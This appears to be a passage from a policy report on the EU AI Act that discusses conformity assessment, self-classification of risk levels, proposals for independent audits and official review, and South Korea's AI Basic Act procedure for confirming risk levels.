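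The company applies to a notified body with a description of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems covered by that system, and the technical documentation for each. It must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. Notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse an approval or a certificate, which makes it harder for a rejected company to look for a more lenient one.

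The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. It then examines the technical documentation and can demand further evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it runs its own. It gets full access to whatever training, validation and testing data the task requires, and can work remotely where that is secure.

Access to the trained model is more restricted. The notified body can examine the model, including its parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and must give reasons for the request. An assessor who suspects that the system fails more often on darker skin would start by testing it and looking through the training images. This order makes sense for that question because the error rates show up in tests and would be very hard to find in the parameters.

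If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the notified body has to explain the refusal in detail. When the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

Nobody has much experience of applying this procedure to AI. In May 2026, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that designation under the AI Act might begin in early 2027.

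### AI inside products

Lift manufacturers already deal with a notified body under the law on lifts. If a lift contains high-risk AI, Article 43(3) of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to follow the lift procedure and include the Act's requirements in it, so that the lift does not need two separate assessments.

Jacobs and colleagues mapped all the procedures available under the Section A laws and found that many differ greatly from Annex VII. Annex VII largely mirrors module H1, which only the laws on lifts and cableways offer. Even a lift manufacturer can choose module G instead, in which a notified body verifies the individual lift but does not audit the manufacturer's quality system. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this verification, which may be enough for brakes and cables, is inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, because one inspection cannot establish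 how the AI will behave later. The assessor also needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour, and to return to check whether it follows its procedures.

The Omnibus largely fixed this problem. Jacobs and colleagues wrote before its adoption, when the Commission was proposing to add an assessment of the quality management system but drop the examination of the technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council kept the examination and added the assessment, with continuing surveillance.

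The same article objects on a more basic level to how the Act classifies AI in products. Such AI is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment under its own safety law. Most of those laws are older than the AI Act, and their drafters categorised products without considering that AI might be a safety component. If AI makes a product more dangerous, the product usually stays in its old category, and the AI is not classified as high-risk. Recital 64 of the Act acknowledges that AI may bring risks to machinery and medical devices that their own laws do not address.

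Machinery law partly makes up for this by requiring an outside assessment when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. This requirement makes the AI high-risk, even after machinery's move to Section B, because the classification rule covers both sections. Most other product laws have no such provision.

Custom-made medical devices are the clearest gap. Software that informs a diagnosis is in the highest risk class of medical devices if a wrong decision could kill the patient. But if a company makes it to order for an individual patient, medical device law does not require an outside assessment unless the device is an implant. The AI in it is then not high-risk under Article 6(1), so the high-risk requirements do not apply by that route. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this gap, which the Omnibus left open.

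It is hard to judge how much this gap matters in practice. Custom-made devices are a small category, medical device law has other safeguards for them, and a product that escapes the high-risk level must still be safe under its own law. When the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component, they were more worried about products being wrongly classed as high-risk. Independent audits of risk levels would not help with the gap, because the fault is in the rule. An auditor who checked the diagnostic software would confirm that the manufacturer had applied Article 6(1) correctly.

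### Products that can avoid a notified body

Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The Toy Safety Directive, for example, lets a manufacturer check its own toys if it follows the standards, and otherwise requires a notified body to examine the design.

It is debatable whether AI that serves as a safety component in such a toy is high-risk. Read literally, Article 6(1) excludes it, because the manufacturer does not have to use an outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading and argue that the toy should be classified as if the manufacturer had applied no standards. Article 43(3) sets conditions for manufacturers who use the standards option for products with high-risk AI, and those conditions would be pointless if using the option meant that the AI was no longer high-risk.

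Recital 20 of the Omnibus fits their view, although a recital only guides interpretation. Under this reading, Article 6(1) does not automatically require a notified body to assess a product with high-risk AI, and the manufacturer keeps whatever choice of procedure the product law gives it. The manufacturer must, however, apply harmonised standards or common specifications for all of the AI Act's requirements as well as the toy standards. AI in a toy can therefore be high-risk without any outside assessor having examined it. It is unclear how the new duty to assess and monitor the quality management system would work in such a case, because Annex VII gives that job to a notified body.

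A product law can also require an outside assessor. If a system is part of a Section A product and also on the Annex III list, the Omnibus requires its provider to follow the product law's procedure. For example, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the list, and if that were the only reason it needed assessment, its provider would assess it internally. But if the software also counts as a medical device of a class that requires a notified body, the provider must have one assess it.

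### After the assessment

After approving a provider's quality management system, a notified body audits the provider periodically, at intervals the Act does not fix. It can visit the places where the provider designs and tests its AI, and it can retest certified systems during the audits. A certificate lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I products, and the provider must pass a reassessment to extend it. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The provider can appeal.

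A provider that uses internal control gets no certificate, so it has no expiry date. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI also has no equivalent of the surveillance audits. The insurer has to keep its quality management system working, but for its applicant ranker it formally verifies that system only once, unless it substantially modifies the ranker.

A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The insurer can retrain the ranker every quarter on new applications without a new assessment if its original documentation provides for this. If it starts using the ranker to decide which employees to promote, it must assess the ranker again because the intended purpose has changed.

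Many cases fall between these and require judgement. Suppose the vendor of the underlying language model replaces it with a newer one, and the ranker starts ordering some candidates differently. Somebody has to run and interpret tests to determine whether this affects compliance. Under Annex VII, the provider must report such a change to the notified body, which decides whether to require a new assessment or only add a supplement to the certificate. Under Annex VI, the insurer decides for itself. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to a list on IPEX, a platform where the EU's parliaments share documents.

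All providers of high-risk systems must also carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to correct problems. They write a plan for this in advance and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission has to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. When a notified body is involved, its audits can cover whether the provider does the monitoring. For the applicant ranker, only the insurer would know whether the monitoring was done, unless a market surveillance authority asked.

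### Assessment starts after classification

None of these steps tests a provider's decision that a system is not high-risk. Serban and colleagues call setting the risk level a preliminary step, which the provider uses to determine whether it must do an assessment. In their flowchart, the process ends if the provider answers "no".

A notified body might still come across a classification mistake. The quality management system has to include a strategy for complying with the Act, so an assessor could ask how the company decides which of its systems are high-risk, perhaps starting with the list of systems in its Annex VII application. But the provider draws up that list, and the Act requires a quality management system only for high-risk AI, so a system wrongly labelled minimal-risk will probably not be on it. The Act does not require the notified body to look for missing systems, and most providers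 of Annex III systems will never deal with a notified body.

Surveillance audits, reassessments and post-market monitoring have the same limit, because they apply only to systems that a provider has already accepted as high-risk. If the insurer adds a scoring function to its CV formatter, the formatter should become high-risk and go through Annex VI for the first time. The insurer has to notice this itself, because no outside assessor has examined the earlier version.

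Products are a partial exception. A notified body examines a lift because lift law requires it, however the manufacturer classifies the lift's AI. An assessor responsible for the whole lift's safety would presumably check what happens if the software that sends cars to busy floors fails, and could find that the manufacturer was wrong to classify that software as a convenience. No outside assessor has a similar opportunity to question the classification of a recruitment tool before it goes on the market.

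### Which of the insurer's systems an outsider would see

If the insurer has assigned the likely levels from the previous section, no notified body would examine any of its six systems.

| System | Level | Conformity assessment | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | High-risk | Internal control | No |
| CV formatter | Not high-risk, by exemption | None | No |
| Life-insurance pricing model | High-risk | Internal control | No |
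| Motor-claims fraud detector | Minimal | None | No |
| Face verification at an office door | Minimal | None | No, unless it becomes remote identification |
| Chat assistant | Limited | None | No |

The insurer would do its own assessment of the applicant ranker and the pricing model, because recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III and life insurance is in point 5. If the chat assistant became high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines because of uses like these, the insurer would assess it internally too.

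The face system is the only one that could require a notified body. This would happen if the insurer replaced the reader at the door with a camera that identifies people in the corridor. The insurer would then have to meet the high-risk requirements and, unless it had fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, pay a notified body to assess the camera. But the insurer classifies the camera itself. If its inventory still listed the camera as one-to-one verification, the insurer would avoid the work of meeting those requirements and the assessment fee, and no notified body would have a reason to visit.

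## The case for compulsory independent audits

The fullest argument for compulsory outside audits under the AI Act comes from the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre for digital technology and society. Berendt and colleagues wrote it in November 2025 as advice to the German government. They object that most providers of high-risk systems check their own products, even in areas like welfare, policing and asylum where mistakes can violate fundamental rights. They want binding third-party audits to complement or replace these internal checks.

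### What the Weizenbaum paper asks for

Berendt and colleagues want Germany to press the European Commission for rules requiring outside audits of all high-risk systems, both before release and afterwards. This would matter most for the seven areas of the Annex III list where providers now assess themselves. (In their closing summary they ask for less, namely audits "where internal conformity assessment is insufficient", and do not explain who would decide that.)

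Berendt and colleagues want auditors to come back because both AI systems and their surroundings change. People who post hate speech invent new slurs and coded phrases, so a filter that worked well last year may now miss a lot. Credit-scoring systems have to cope with shifts in the economy. They compare repeat audits to regular car safety inspections, but do not propose an interval.

A central register would hold the audit results. Authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the general public could consult it, as long as personal data stayed protected. If the hypothetical insurer's applicant ranker were in the register, a rejected applicant could read the independent auditor's conclusions about it. The Act's own database contains only what the insurer reports about itself.

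Affected people would also help with the audits. The Act already requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it, but it does not require them to consult the people concerned. Berendt and colleagues think that welfare claimants or job applicants could point out harms that a purely technical test overlooks, and they want public funding for trials of such "participatory audits". They also want funding for organisations that help people complain.

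Two of the nine authors, Vasilios Danos and Fabian Langer, work for TÜV Informationstechnik, part of a German group that sells assessments of this kind and would gain business from compulsory audits. Most of the other authors are academics, and readers can judge the reasoning without trusting anyone's motives. But the paper doesn't estimate what the audits would cost, and a seller's opinion is least reliable on that question.

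### Audits by researchers and journalists

In their 2024 paper, Hartmann and colleagues compare the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a negative opinion, the auditor recommends fixes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers demand data from the platforms, a right the AI Act does not give them for high-risk systems.

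Hartmann and colleagues want the AI Act to include that right of access and extend it to campaign groups and journalists. The minimum would be "black-box" access, which means feeding a system test inputs and observing its outputs. They also want audit results published unless these contain real trade secrets, and good-faith auditors protected from lawsuits. Some audits would be voluntary, encouraged by public funding or tax benefits. They concede that outside groups may lack the money and technical skill to examine a system thoroughly, so they would keep internal and official audits as well.

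### Earlier calls for outside assessment

European data protection authorities asked for compulsory outside assessment two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's institutions. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), they recommended that a third party generally assess high-risk AI before it goes on the market. They acknowledged that data protection law has no such requirement, but said the risks of AI "are yet to be fully understood". They also wanted an outside auditor to confirm that a product complied with data protection law before it received the CE mark. The EDPS later repeated the call for third-party assessment in comments on the EU's position for international negotiations.

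The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) called for the same kind of check on foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on. In the United States, the researcher Deborah Raji proposed a system in which reports of harm would determine which AI products to audit first. Under her proposal, as described in Stanford HAI's *Third-Party Auditor Access for AI Accountability*, an independent board would certify auditors and set their standards, and the law would protect their access. EU lawmakers adopted outside assessment only for the biometric systems and products described in the previous section.

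Other campaigners worried about the risk level itself. In September 2023, when lawmakers were about to let providers decide that a listed system was not high-risk, 118 organisations signed *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC. They objected that a company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it. They wanted to restore the Commission's original draft, which made every system on the list high-risk. When the Commission proposed in 2025 to stop registering exempt systems, epicenter.works' open letter *A call to EU legislators* urged lawmakers to keep the register. These campaigners wanted to abolish the provider's discretion or at least make its use public, which would leave much less for an independent auditor to review.

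### From auditing systems to auditing labels

The Weizenbaum paper proposes compulsory audits for systems already labelled high-risk. An auditor would examine the insurer's applicant ranker but not its CV formatter, which the insurer has declared exempt, even if the formatter had started dropping lines that recruiters care about. Berendt and colleagues do not propose the further step of auditing the label itself.

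They come closest when they ask Germany to promote participatory audits of systems that have serious social consequences but are not classified as high-risk. The auditors would look for harm and would not have to check whether the classification was correct. But an auditor who found that the CV formatter was deleting parental leave, leaving unexplained gaps in parents' CVs, would have reason to question its exemption.

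An argument for compulsory audits of the labels themselves needs five premises:

1. A lower risk level benefits the provider.
2. A lower level removes later checks.
3. Authorities seldom see the decision.
4. Outsiders find errors that insiders miss.
5. The gain is worth the cost.

### A lower level benefits the provider

The civil liberties group Statewatch signed the 2023 statement and, in *Dangerous loophole in the AI Act must be closed to protect rights*, called self-classification "an obvious invitation" to avoid the high-risk label. The Weizenbaum proposal would strengthen the incentive to avoid it. If a high-risk label also meant an auditor's fee, repeat visits and an entry in a public register, the insurer would save more by calling its formatter exempt. Supporters of compulsory audits for high-risk systems therefore have an extra reason to want someone to check the labels.

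A provider can also lose by assigning its AI too low a risk level. A bank buying recruitment software may insist on seeing the high-risk documentation and refuse to buy from a vendor that has none. A vendor caught with the wrong level may have to rebuild its product to a deadline, with its customers watching. Some lawyers will advise a cautious company to accept the high-risk level in any doubtful case.

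These deterrents work best when the mistake would be obvious. The insurer would be foolish to label its applicant ranker minimal-risk, but it could reasonably argue either way about the formatter, and Article 80 imposes no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time. A manager who chooses the lower level saves money now and risks having to do the same work later. This is enough to support the premise, which concerns only what providers stand to gain. How often they act on that incentive is an empirical question.

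### A lower level removes later checks

A provider that decides its system is not high-risk skips the conformity assessment, the quality management system and the formal monitoring after sale. Other laws still apply, so an employer that discriminates against older applicants breaks employment law however its software is classified. The EDPB and EDPS noted in their 2021 opinion that a provider cannot foresee every use of its product. They said that even if the provider concludes that the system is not high-risk, the organisation using it should still make its own, more detailed data protection assessment where the law requires one.

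This second look could catch some wrong labels, but it is another internal check, made by a customer that may have bought the product because it came without high-risk duties. It also covers only the processing of personal data.

A sceptic could use the Weizenbaum paper's own criticism of self-assessment against this premise. For most uses on the list, providers would do the conformity assessment themselves, and a low label lets them skip it. If self-assessment is as unreliable as Berendt and colleagues believe, society loses little when they do.

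A low label can also deprive other people of evidence, because a high-risk provider must keep technical documentation and build its system to record events automatically. An authority investigating a complaint about the applicant ranker could demand those records, but the maker of a supposedly minimal-risk ranker might never have created them. If the Commission adopted the Weizenbaum proposal, a low label would also remove the only outside check before sale, which would make this premise much stronger.

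### Authorities seldom see the decision

Amnesty International, which also published the 2023 statement, shared the signatories' fear that national authorities would lack the resources to monitor providers' self-assessments. Nobody can test this yet, because the high-risk rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027. The claim that authorities will seldom check these assessments is a forecast based on what the law requires providers to send and how many systems there are.

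The EU database is the best evidence against the forecast. Lawmakers kept the duty to register exempt systems, as the EDPB and EDPS had recommended in *Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). The two bodies had warned that without registration, providers would have an incentive to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". An official checking recruitment tools will be able to list every one whose provider claims an exemption and start with the least plausible claims.

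But the EDPB and EDPS valued registration partly because it would show the public and prospective buyers why a provider considered its system harmless. The final law dropped the summary of grounds that would have contained this explanation. And if the insurer classes its formatter as ordinary document software, the formatter will not be in the database. An auditor working through the insurer's inventory would at least see the formatter's name and could ask what it does. The premise is therefore well founded for unregistered systems but doubtful for registered exemptions, which an energetic authority could review without private auditors.

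### Outsiders find errors that insiders miss

Berendt and colleagues support this claim with two examples, a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam and recruitment software from the American company Workday. They write that internal checks failed to detect or disclose the harm in either case.

Rotterdam had used the model since 2018, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025). It scored each welfare recipient's risk of fraud, and the scores helped the city decide whom to investigate. Some people only had to send in documents, but investigators visited others at home, reportedly sifting through laundry and counting toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that some of the people flagged had lost part or all of their benefits because of small errors.

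According to the Pulitzer Center, Accenture, the consultancy that built the model, promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and the alderman Richard Moti said there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs. To test these claims, Lighthouse Reports (2023) and the magazine *Wired* used freedom-of-information laws and the courts to obtain technical details. They acquired the model and its training data, reconstructed the system and tested how it scored people. In their article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, they report that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

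The Rotterdam case is good evidence for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for audits by hired firms, because the journalists had no contract with the city, chose their own questions and could publish the answers. But they depended on luck. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that Rotterdam officials sent them key information by accident, and that most municipalities are less forthcoming. A compulsory audit would entitle the auditor to such information.

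Another outsider, Rotterdam's public audit office, had warned in April 2021 that the city's algorithms could produce biased outcomes, in a report called *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"; Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021). A question in the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021) summarised the criticism as poor control of risks to transparency, responsibility and fairness. Within days, a trade union and a civil rights group (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, 2021) asked the city council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. The city executive accepted all of the audit office's recommendations. A public body with no fee at stake had therefore identified the danger nearly two years before the journalists published their proof, which came from testing the model itself.

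The Workday example does not support the premise. Berendt and colleagues describe the company's software as "conditionally certified" to have put some applicants at a disadvantage because of their race, age or disability. But the title of the article they cite, by the law firm Proskauer Rose, refers to the "conditional certification" of a claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In this procedural step, the court allowed people who say the software disadvantaged them because of their age to pursue their claims together. The certified claim did not concern race or disability. The court had not yet decided whether the software discriminated, so the ruling cannot show that Workday's internal checks missed a harm.

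Hartmann and colleagues give better examples. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products using access that any customer could buy. They found that the products worked worst for women with darker skin, and several companies then improved theirs. The US government's standards institute had been testing face recognition regularly, but had not measured differences between demographic groups. The institute was also independent of the companies, so independence was not enough. Someone also had to think of measuring those differences.

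Hartmann and colleagues also cite Wirecard, the German payments company whose auditors examined its accounts several times without uncovering the fraud that journalists later exposed. The case gives reason to doubt that paid audits will do what reporters did in Rotterdam.

These cases all became famous because the usual checks failed. Newspapers don't cover the faults that a company's own testers find and fix before release, so a collection of scandals cannot show whether outsiders are generally better at finding errors. Insiders also know their systems best and can intervene at any stage of development, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge. But the cases do show that insiders' assurances can be badly wrong, and that outsiders with enough access can sometimes prove it.

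None of the cases involved a wrong risk level either. An auditor who checked only the risk level could have correctly classified Rotterdam's model as high-risk without noticing that it discriminated. It is still reasonable to expect outside auditors to help get risk levels right. An auditor who has seen thirty CV formatters will know better than an insurer's compliance officer who has seen one which features usually go beyond a "narrow procedural task". The auditor can also read the sales brochure more impartially than someone who wrote it. This argument rests on the nature of the task, though, and the Rotterdam case adds little to it.

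### The gain is worth the cost

Employers have made the most practical objection. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable, and its *Required evaluations* cites a reply from the HR Policy Association, which represents large employers. The association opposed requiring outside audits of employment AI at that time because "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for bias and fairness did not exist. It also feared that audits would be burdensome, expose intellectual property and deepen mistrust of the technology. NTIA's *AI system evaluations* records that commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on the criteria.

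This is a strong objection to auditing whether a system is fair, since a system can pass one measure of fairness and fail another. To audit a risk level, an auditor compares the system, such as the insurer's formatter, with the wording of the Act. That requires no agreed measure of bias and seldom requires the source code, so the company's trade secrets are at less risk. Auditors will still disagree about borderline systems, especially while the Commission's guidelines are in draft. But the provider has to apply the same unclear rules, and a second opinion is most useful in those cases.

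Label audits save work on each system, but they have to cover more systems, which partly offsets the saving. The Weizenbaum audits would cover the insurer's two high-risk systems. A label audit has to cover all six, because mistakes are most likely among the four with lower levels. At a large bank, auditors would spend most of their time confirming that ordinary software is low-risk. Supporters of label audits therefore need to show that auditors can dismiss the easy cases quickly, or that wrong labels are common enough to justify the search.

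Even an inexpensive audit is wasted if nobody has to act on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that New York City's compulsory bias audits "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. One reason it gave is that employers had to publish the results but did not have to stop using a biased tool. Legislators had assumed that publicity would be enough.

Similarly, an auditor could report that the CV formatter is high-risk, and the insurer could leave the label unchanged. For the audit to have an effect, the law would have to require the insurer to correct the level or justify it within a fixed period, as platforms must do under the Digital Services Act, or the report would have to go to a market surveillance authority with the power to decide.

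## The case for checks by public authorities instead

Since only a public authority can order a provider to correct a wrong risk level, the authority could also do the checking. That would spare the provider a fee and avoid relying on auditors who want to please their clients. The authority could check some systems after release, as the AI Act now provides, or review doubtful levels before release, as the European Parliament proposed in 2023.

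### Why EU lawmakers let providers decide

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it wanted providers of most listed systems to check their own compliance, and it wanted authorities to enforce the rules strictly afterwards. It argued that AI was changing fast and that auditors were only beginning to develop expertise in it. Professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the listed uses mostly threaten people's rights. The Commission therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

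For enforcement, the Commission relied on a public database of high-risk systems, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and fines large enough to deter violations. In its consultation, more than half of those who commented on enforcement favoured combining self-assessment with later official checks. Support was especially strong among business associations.

Another argument for letting providers classify their own systems is that the Act bases the risk level on a system's intended purpose, which the provider is the first to know. To classify the hypothetical insurer's CV formatter, an official would have to start by asking the insurer what it built the formatter to do.

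Members of the European Parliament accepted much of this reasoning. Parliament's *DRAFT Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) called it "essential to develop a more adequate capacity" for outside assessment. But the draft kept self-assessment as the general rule, again because certifiers lacked experience with this kind of risk.

Outside assessors were still scarce in 2026. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus, they blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. They also allowed notified bodies that already work under product laws to assess high-risk AI in products for 18 months from July 2026, under certain conditions, before being designated under the AI Act. If there are too few assessors even for AI in lifts and medical devices, a new duty to audit every organisation's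 risk levels could take assessors away from that work. However, lawmakers said the public authorities were late too, so scarcity is an argument against both kinds of check.

The Commission's 2021 reasons for self-assessment also fit the present Act less well than they fitted the original draft. In that draft, every system on the list was high-risk, so providers only had to recognise their product in the list. The Commission was defending self-assessment of compliance with the duties that followed. Lawmakers later added the exemption, which lets providers decide that a listed system is exempt from those duties. A shortage of people who can test AI for bias is a weak reason to leave that decision unchecked, because checking it takes much less technical skill.

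### Critics who find the rules too demanding already

Some critics would object to any further check, whoever performs it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) accuses the EU of overregulation and of demanding too much from high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give the EU more time. For a company that already struggles with the high-risk requirements, an audit of its whole inventory would be another expense. But it could also reduce the company's burden if the auditor found that it had rated some systems too high.

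Martin Ebers, another legal scholar, supports risk-based regulation but argues that the Act does not deliver it. He says the Act's drafters never explained how they chose the areas in Annex III. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) proposed adding further uses with little or no justification. Ebers also doubts the consultation behind the original proposal, because the Commission asked closed questions with suggested answers and reported inconsistent numbers of participants.

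Ebers also objects that the Act does not weigh risks against benefits. Under medical device law, a manufacturer can justify some risks by showing that the benefits to patients outweigh them. He finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off, for example for a very accurate diagnostic system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

The resulting categories are too broad in some places and too narrow in others. A tool that finds duplicate records can be listed because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. Health software that does not count as a medical device may affect patients physically or mentally and still be subject to almost no requirements.

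If Ebers is right, an auditor can confirm a risk level without learning much about the danger. The insurer's motor-claims fraud detector is correctly labelled minimal-risk, even if its mistakes leave people without a car for a long time. An official would reach the same answer, so this criticism is a reason to improve the list rather than to prefer authorities over auditors. The Commission has the power to improve it, and Ebers wants it to do so on the basis of evidence about actual harms and benefits. Reports from auditors or authorities could supply some of that evidence if they recorded not only wrong labels but also harmful systems whose labels are correct.

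Checking a risk label can still be worthwhile when the category is a poor measure of danger, because the duties that come with a high-risk label produce records that may help a rejected job applicant.

### The Parliament's plan for review before release

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the three positions that the EU's institutions brought to their final negotiations on who could remove a listed system from the high-risk level. The Commission's draft allowed no exemption. In December 2022 the Council proposed one for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and left providers to apply it. The Parliament wanted providers to tell an authority before applying an exemption.

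Under the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the amendments it adopted that June, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. The procedure had four steps:

1. A provider that thought its listed system posed no significant risk sent a reasoned notification to the national authority. If it intended the system for two or more member states, it wrote to a new EU-level AI Office instead.
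2. The authority reviewed the notification.
3. If the authority thought the provider had misclassified the system, it had three months to reply.
4. A provider that released a misclassified system before the deadline for objections faced a fine.

Suppose the insurer had notified the authority that its CV formatter only rearranged text. An official could have asked for a few sample CVs, noticed that the long ones came out shorter, and objected before the formatter affected anyone's application. Under the final Act, the insurer can start using the formatter as soon as it enters it in the EU database, and no official has to look at the entry by a set date.

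The plan's weak point was that the authority had to reply only if it disagreed. An understaffed authority would let many notifications pass without reading them, and providers might present its silence to customers as approval. Like today's register, the plan also missed systems whose providers denied that the list applied.

The negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 without this procedure. They worked behind closed doors, and they appear to have given no official explanation for dropping it. Workload is a likely reason, because most of the authorities that would have had to answer within three months did not exist yet. The negotiators also replaced the Parliament's open question about significant risk with four narrower conditions, which a provider can more plausibly apply by itself. The procedure also did not satisfy the campaigners who wanted no exemption at all.

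The duty to register is the only part of the plan that remains. Lawmakers saved it in a provisional deal in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*.

### South Korea's official confirmation

South Korea already has a procedure for companies to ask the government about an AI system's risk level. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places special duties on "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk level. The lawyer Lee Keun-woo explains the procedure in the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* ("The unfamiliar name 'high-impact AI'"), published by 정 (2026).

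The law requires a company to classify its own system first. The company starts by comparing the system with ten areas, including healthcare, nuclear plants, transport, school assessment, and decisions such as recruitment and loan screening. It then considers how serious the effects could be, how often harm might occur, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much a human actually intervenes. Lee gives an example very similar to the insurer's two recruitment systems. An AI that corrects typing errors in CVs only assists people, while one that scores and ranks applicants effectively decides who fails. He warns that a human signature on the form will not help much if recruiters simply copy the ranking.

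Lee also advises companies to record why they concluded that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove that they reviewed it. Companies that buy AI should secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents.

A company that remains unsure can apply online to the Ministry of Science and ICT with a description of the product and an outline of the training data. According to Asia Business Daily, the draft rules of November 2025 required the ministry to consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible harm to fundamental rights, and to answer within 30 days. The ministry can extend this deadline once, by 30 days. It can also consult an expert committee, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

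The procedure gives an honest company an official answer about its product before release, which the EU's register does not. But a company that expects an unwelcome answer has little reason to ask. The ministry therefore sees cases from careful companies that are unsure of their label, and probably few from companies that are confident in a wrong label or would rather not know.

There is little record of how well this works. The ministry does not appear to have published how many confirmations it has issued or how often it disagreed with a company. The nearest figures are for its free help desk, which gives advice but does not decide whether a system is high-impact. The desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties, according to the *Electronic Times* report *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026). The same report describes continuing confusion about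 the criteria for high-impact AI.

Before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, companies doubted that the government had the expertise to judge their systems. One critic said in *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared* (2025), "It's not even clear how many AI experts there are in Korea". The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* also describes the government's preparations during 2025 as insufficient.

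The ministry has since begun to revise its guidelines on what counts as high-impact. *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* (서울신문, 2026) reports that the ministry aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, partly to reduce confusion in medicine and transport. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026) reports that critics were still complaining in November 2026 that it was unclear who owed which duties. Officials who decide individual cases need clear criteria as much as companies and auditors do.

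Enforcement has barely begun either. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. Companies therefore have less reason to seek confirmation now than they will later, so a low number of requests in 2026 would be weak evidence about the procedure itself.

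The ministry may also have a conflict of interest. It promotes the country's AI industry and describes its approach as "minimum regulation", so it may hesitate to slow the industry down, just as a paid auditor may hesitate to upset a client.

### How ready the European authorities are

Both kinds of official check need authorities with enough competent staff. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the notified bodies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website about the Act, counted how many had done so by 17 June 2026.

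| Situation in June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated | 9 |
| A draft law, an announcement or only one authority | 12 |
| No authority designated | 6 |

Of the five most populous member states, only Italy had designated both, while Germany, France, Spain and Poland were in the middle group. Some countries have probably caught up since. Uuk reports that member states compared their experiences of market surveillance in November 2026 at a meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate their work on the Act. But a national authority created in 2026 will have had little time to hire and train staff before the rules for listed uses apply in December 2027.

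Each country's choice of authorities suggests what expertise they have. Cyprus and Lithuania chose their communications regulators, and Italy its cybersecurity agency. These bodies employ engineers and know how to supervise companies, but they have had little reason to learn how employers select staff or how welfare offices assess claims. Ireland instead designated 15 existing bodies, and Finland's authorities include its energy authority and medicines agency. A specialist body will understand its own sector better, but a small country may struggle to give each of 15 bodies someone who understands AI.

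All 27 member states have also named authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and ombudsmen. Belgium has 20 on the Commission's list and Hungary has one. Staff at these authorities may be better placed than telecoms engineers to see why a recruitment tool matters. Since the Omnibus, however, the authorities have to request documents under the AI Act through the market surveillance authority. If their country has not designated one, they must rely on their powers under other laws.

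Governments also differ in how far they separate supervision from their other interests. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority. Denmark chose its Agency for Digital Government to coordinate supervision. The Act requires these authorities to act independently and impartially, but a rejected welfare claimant might reasonably prefer someone outside the government to check a government system's risk level.

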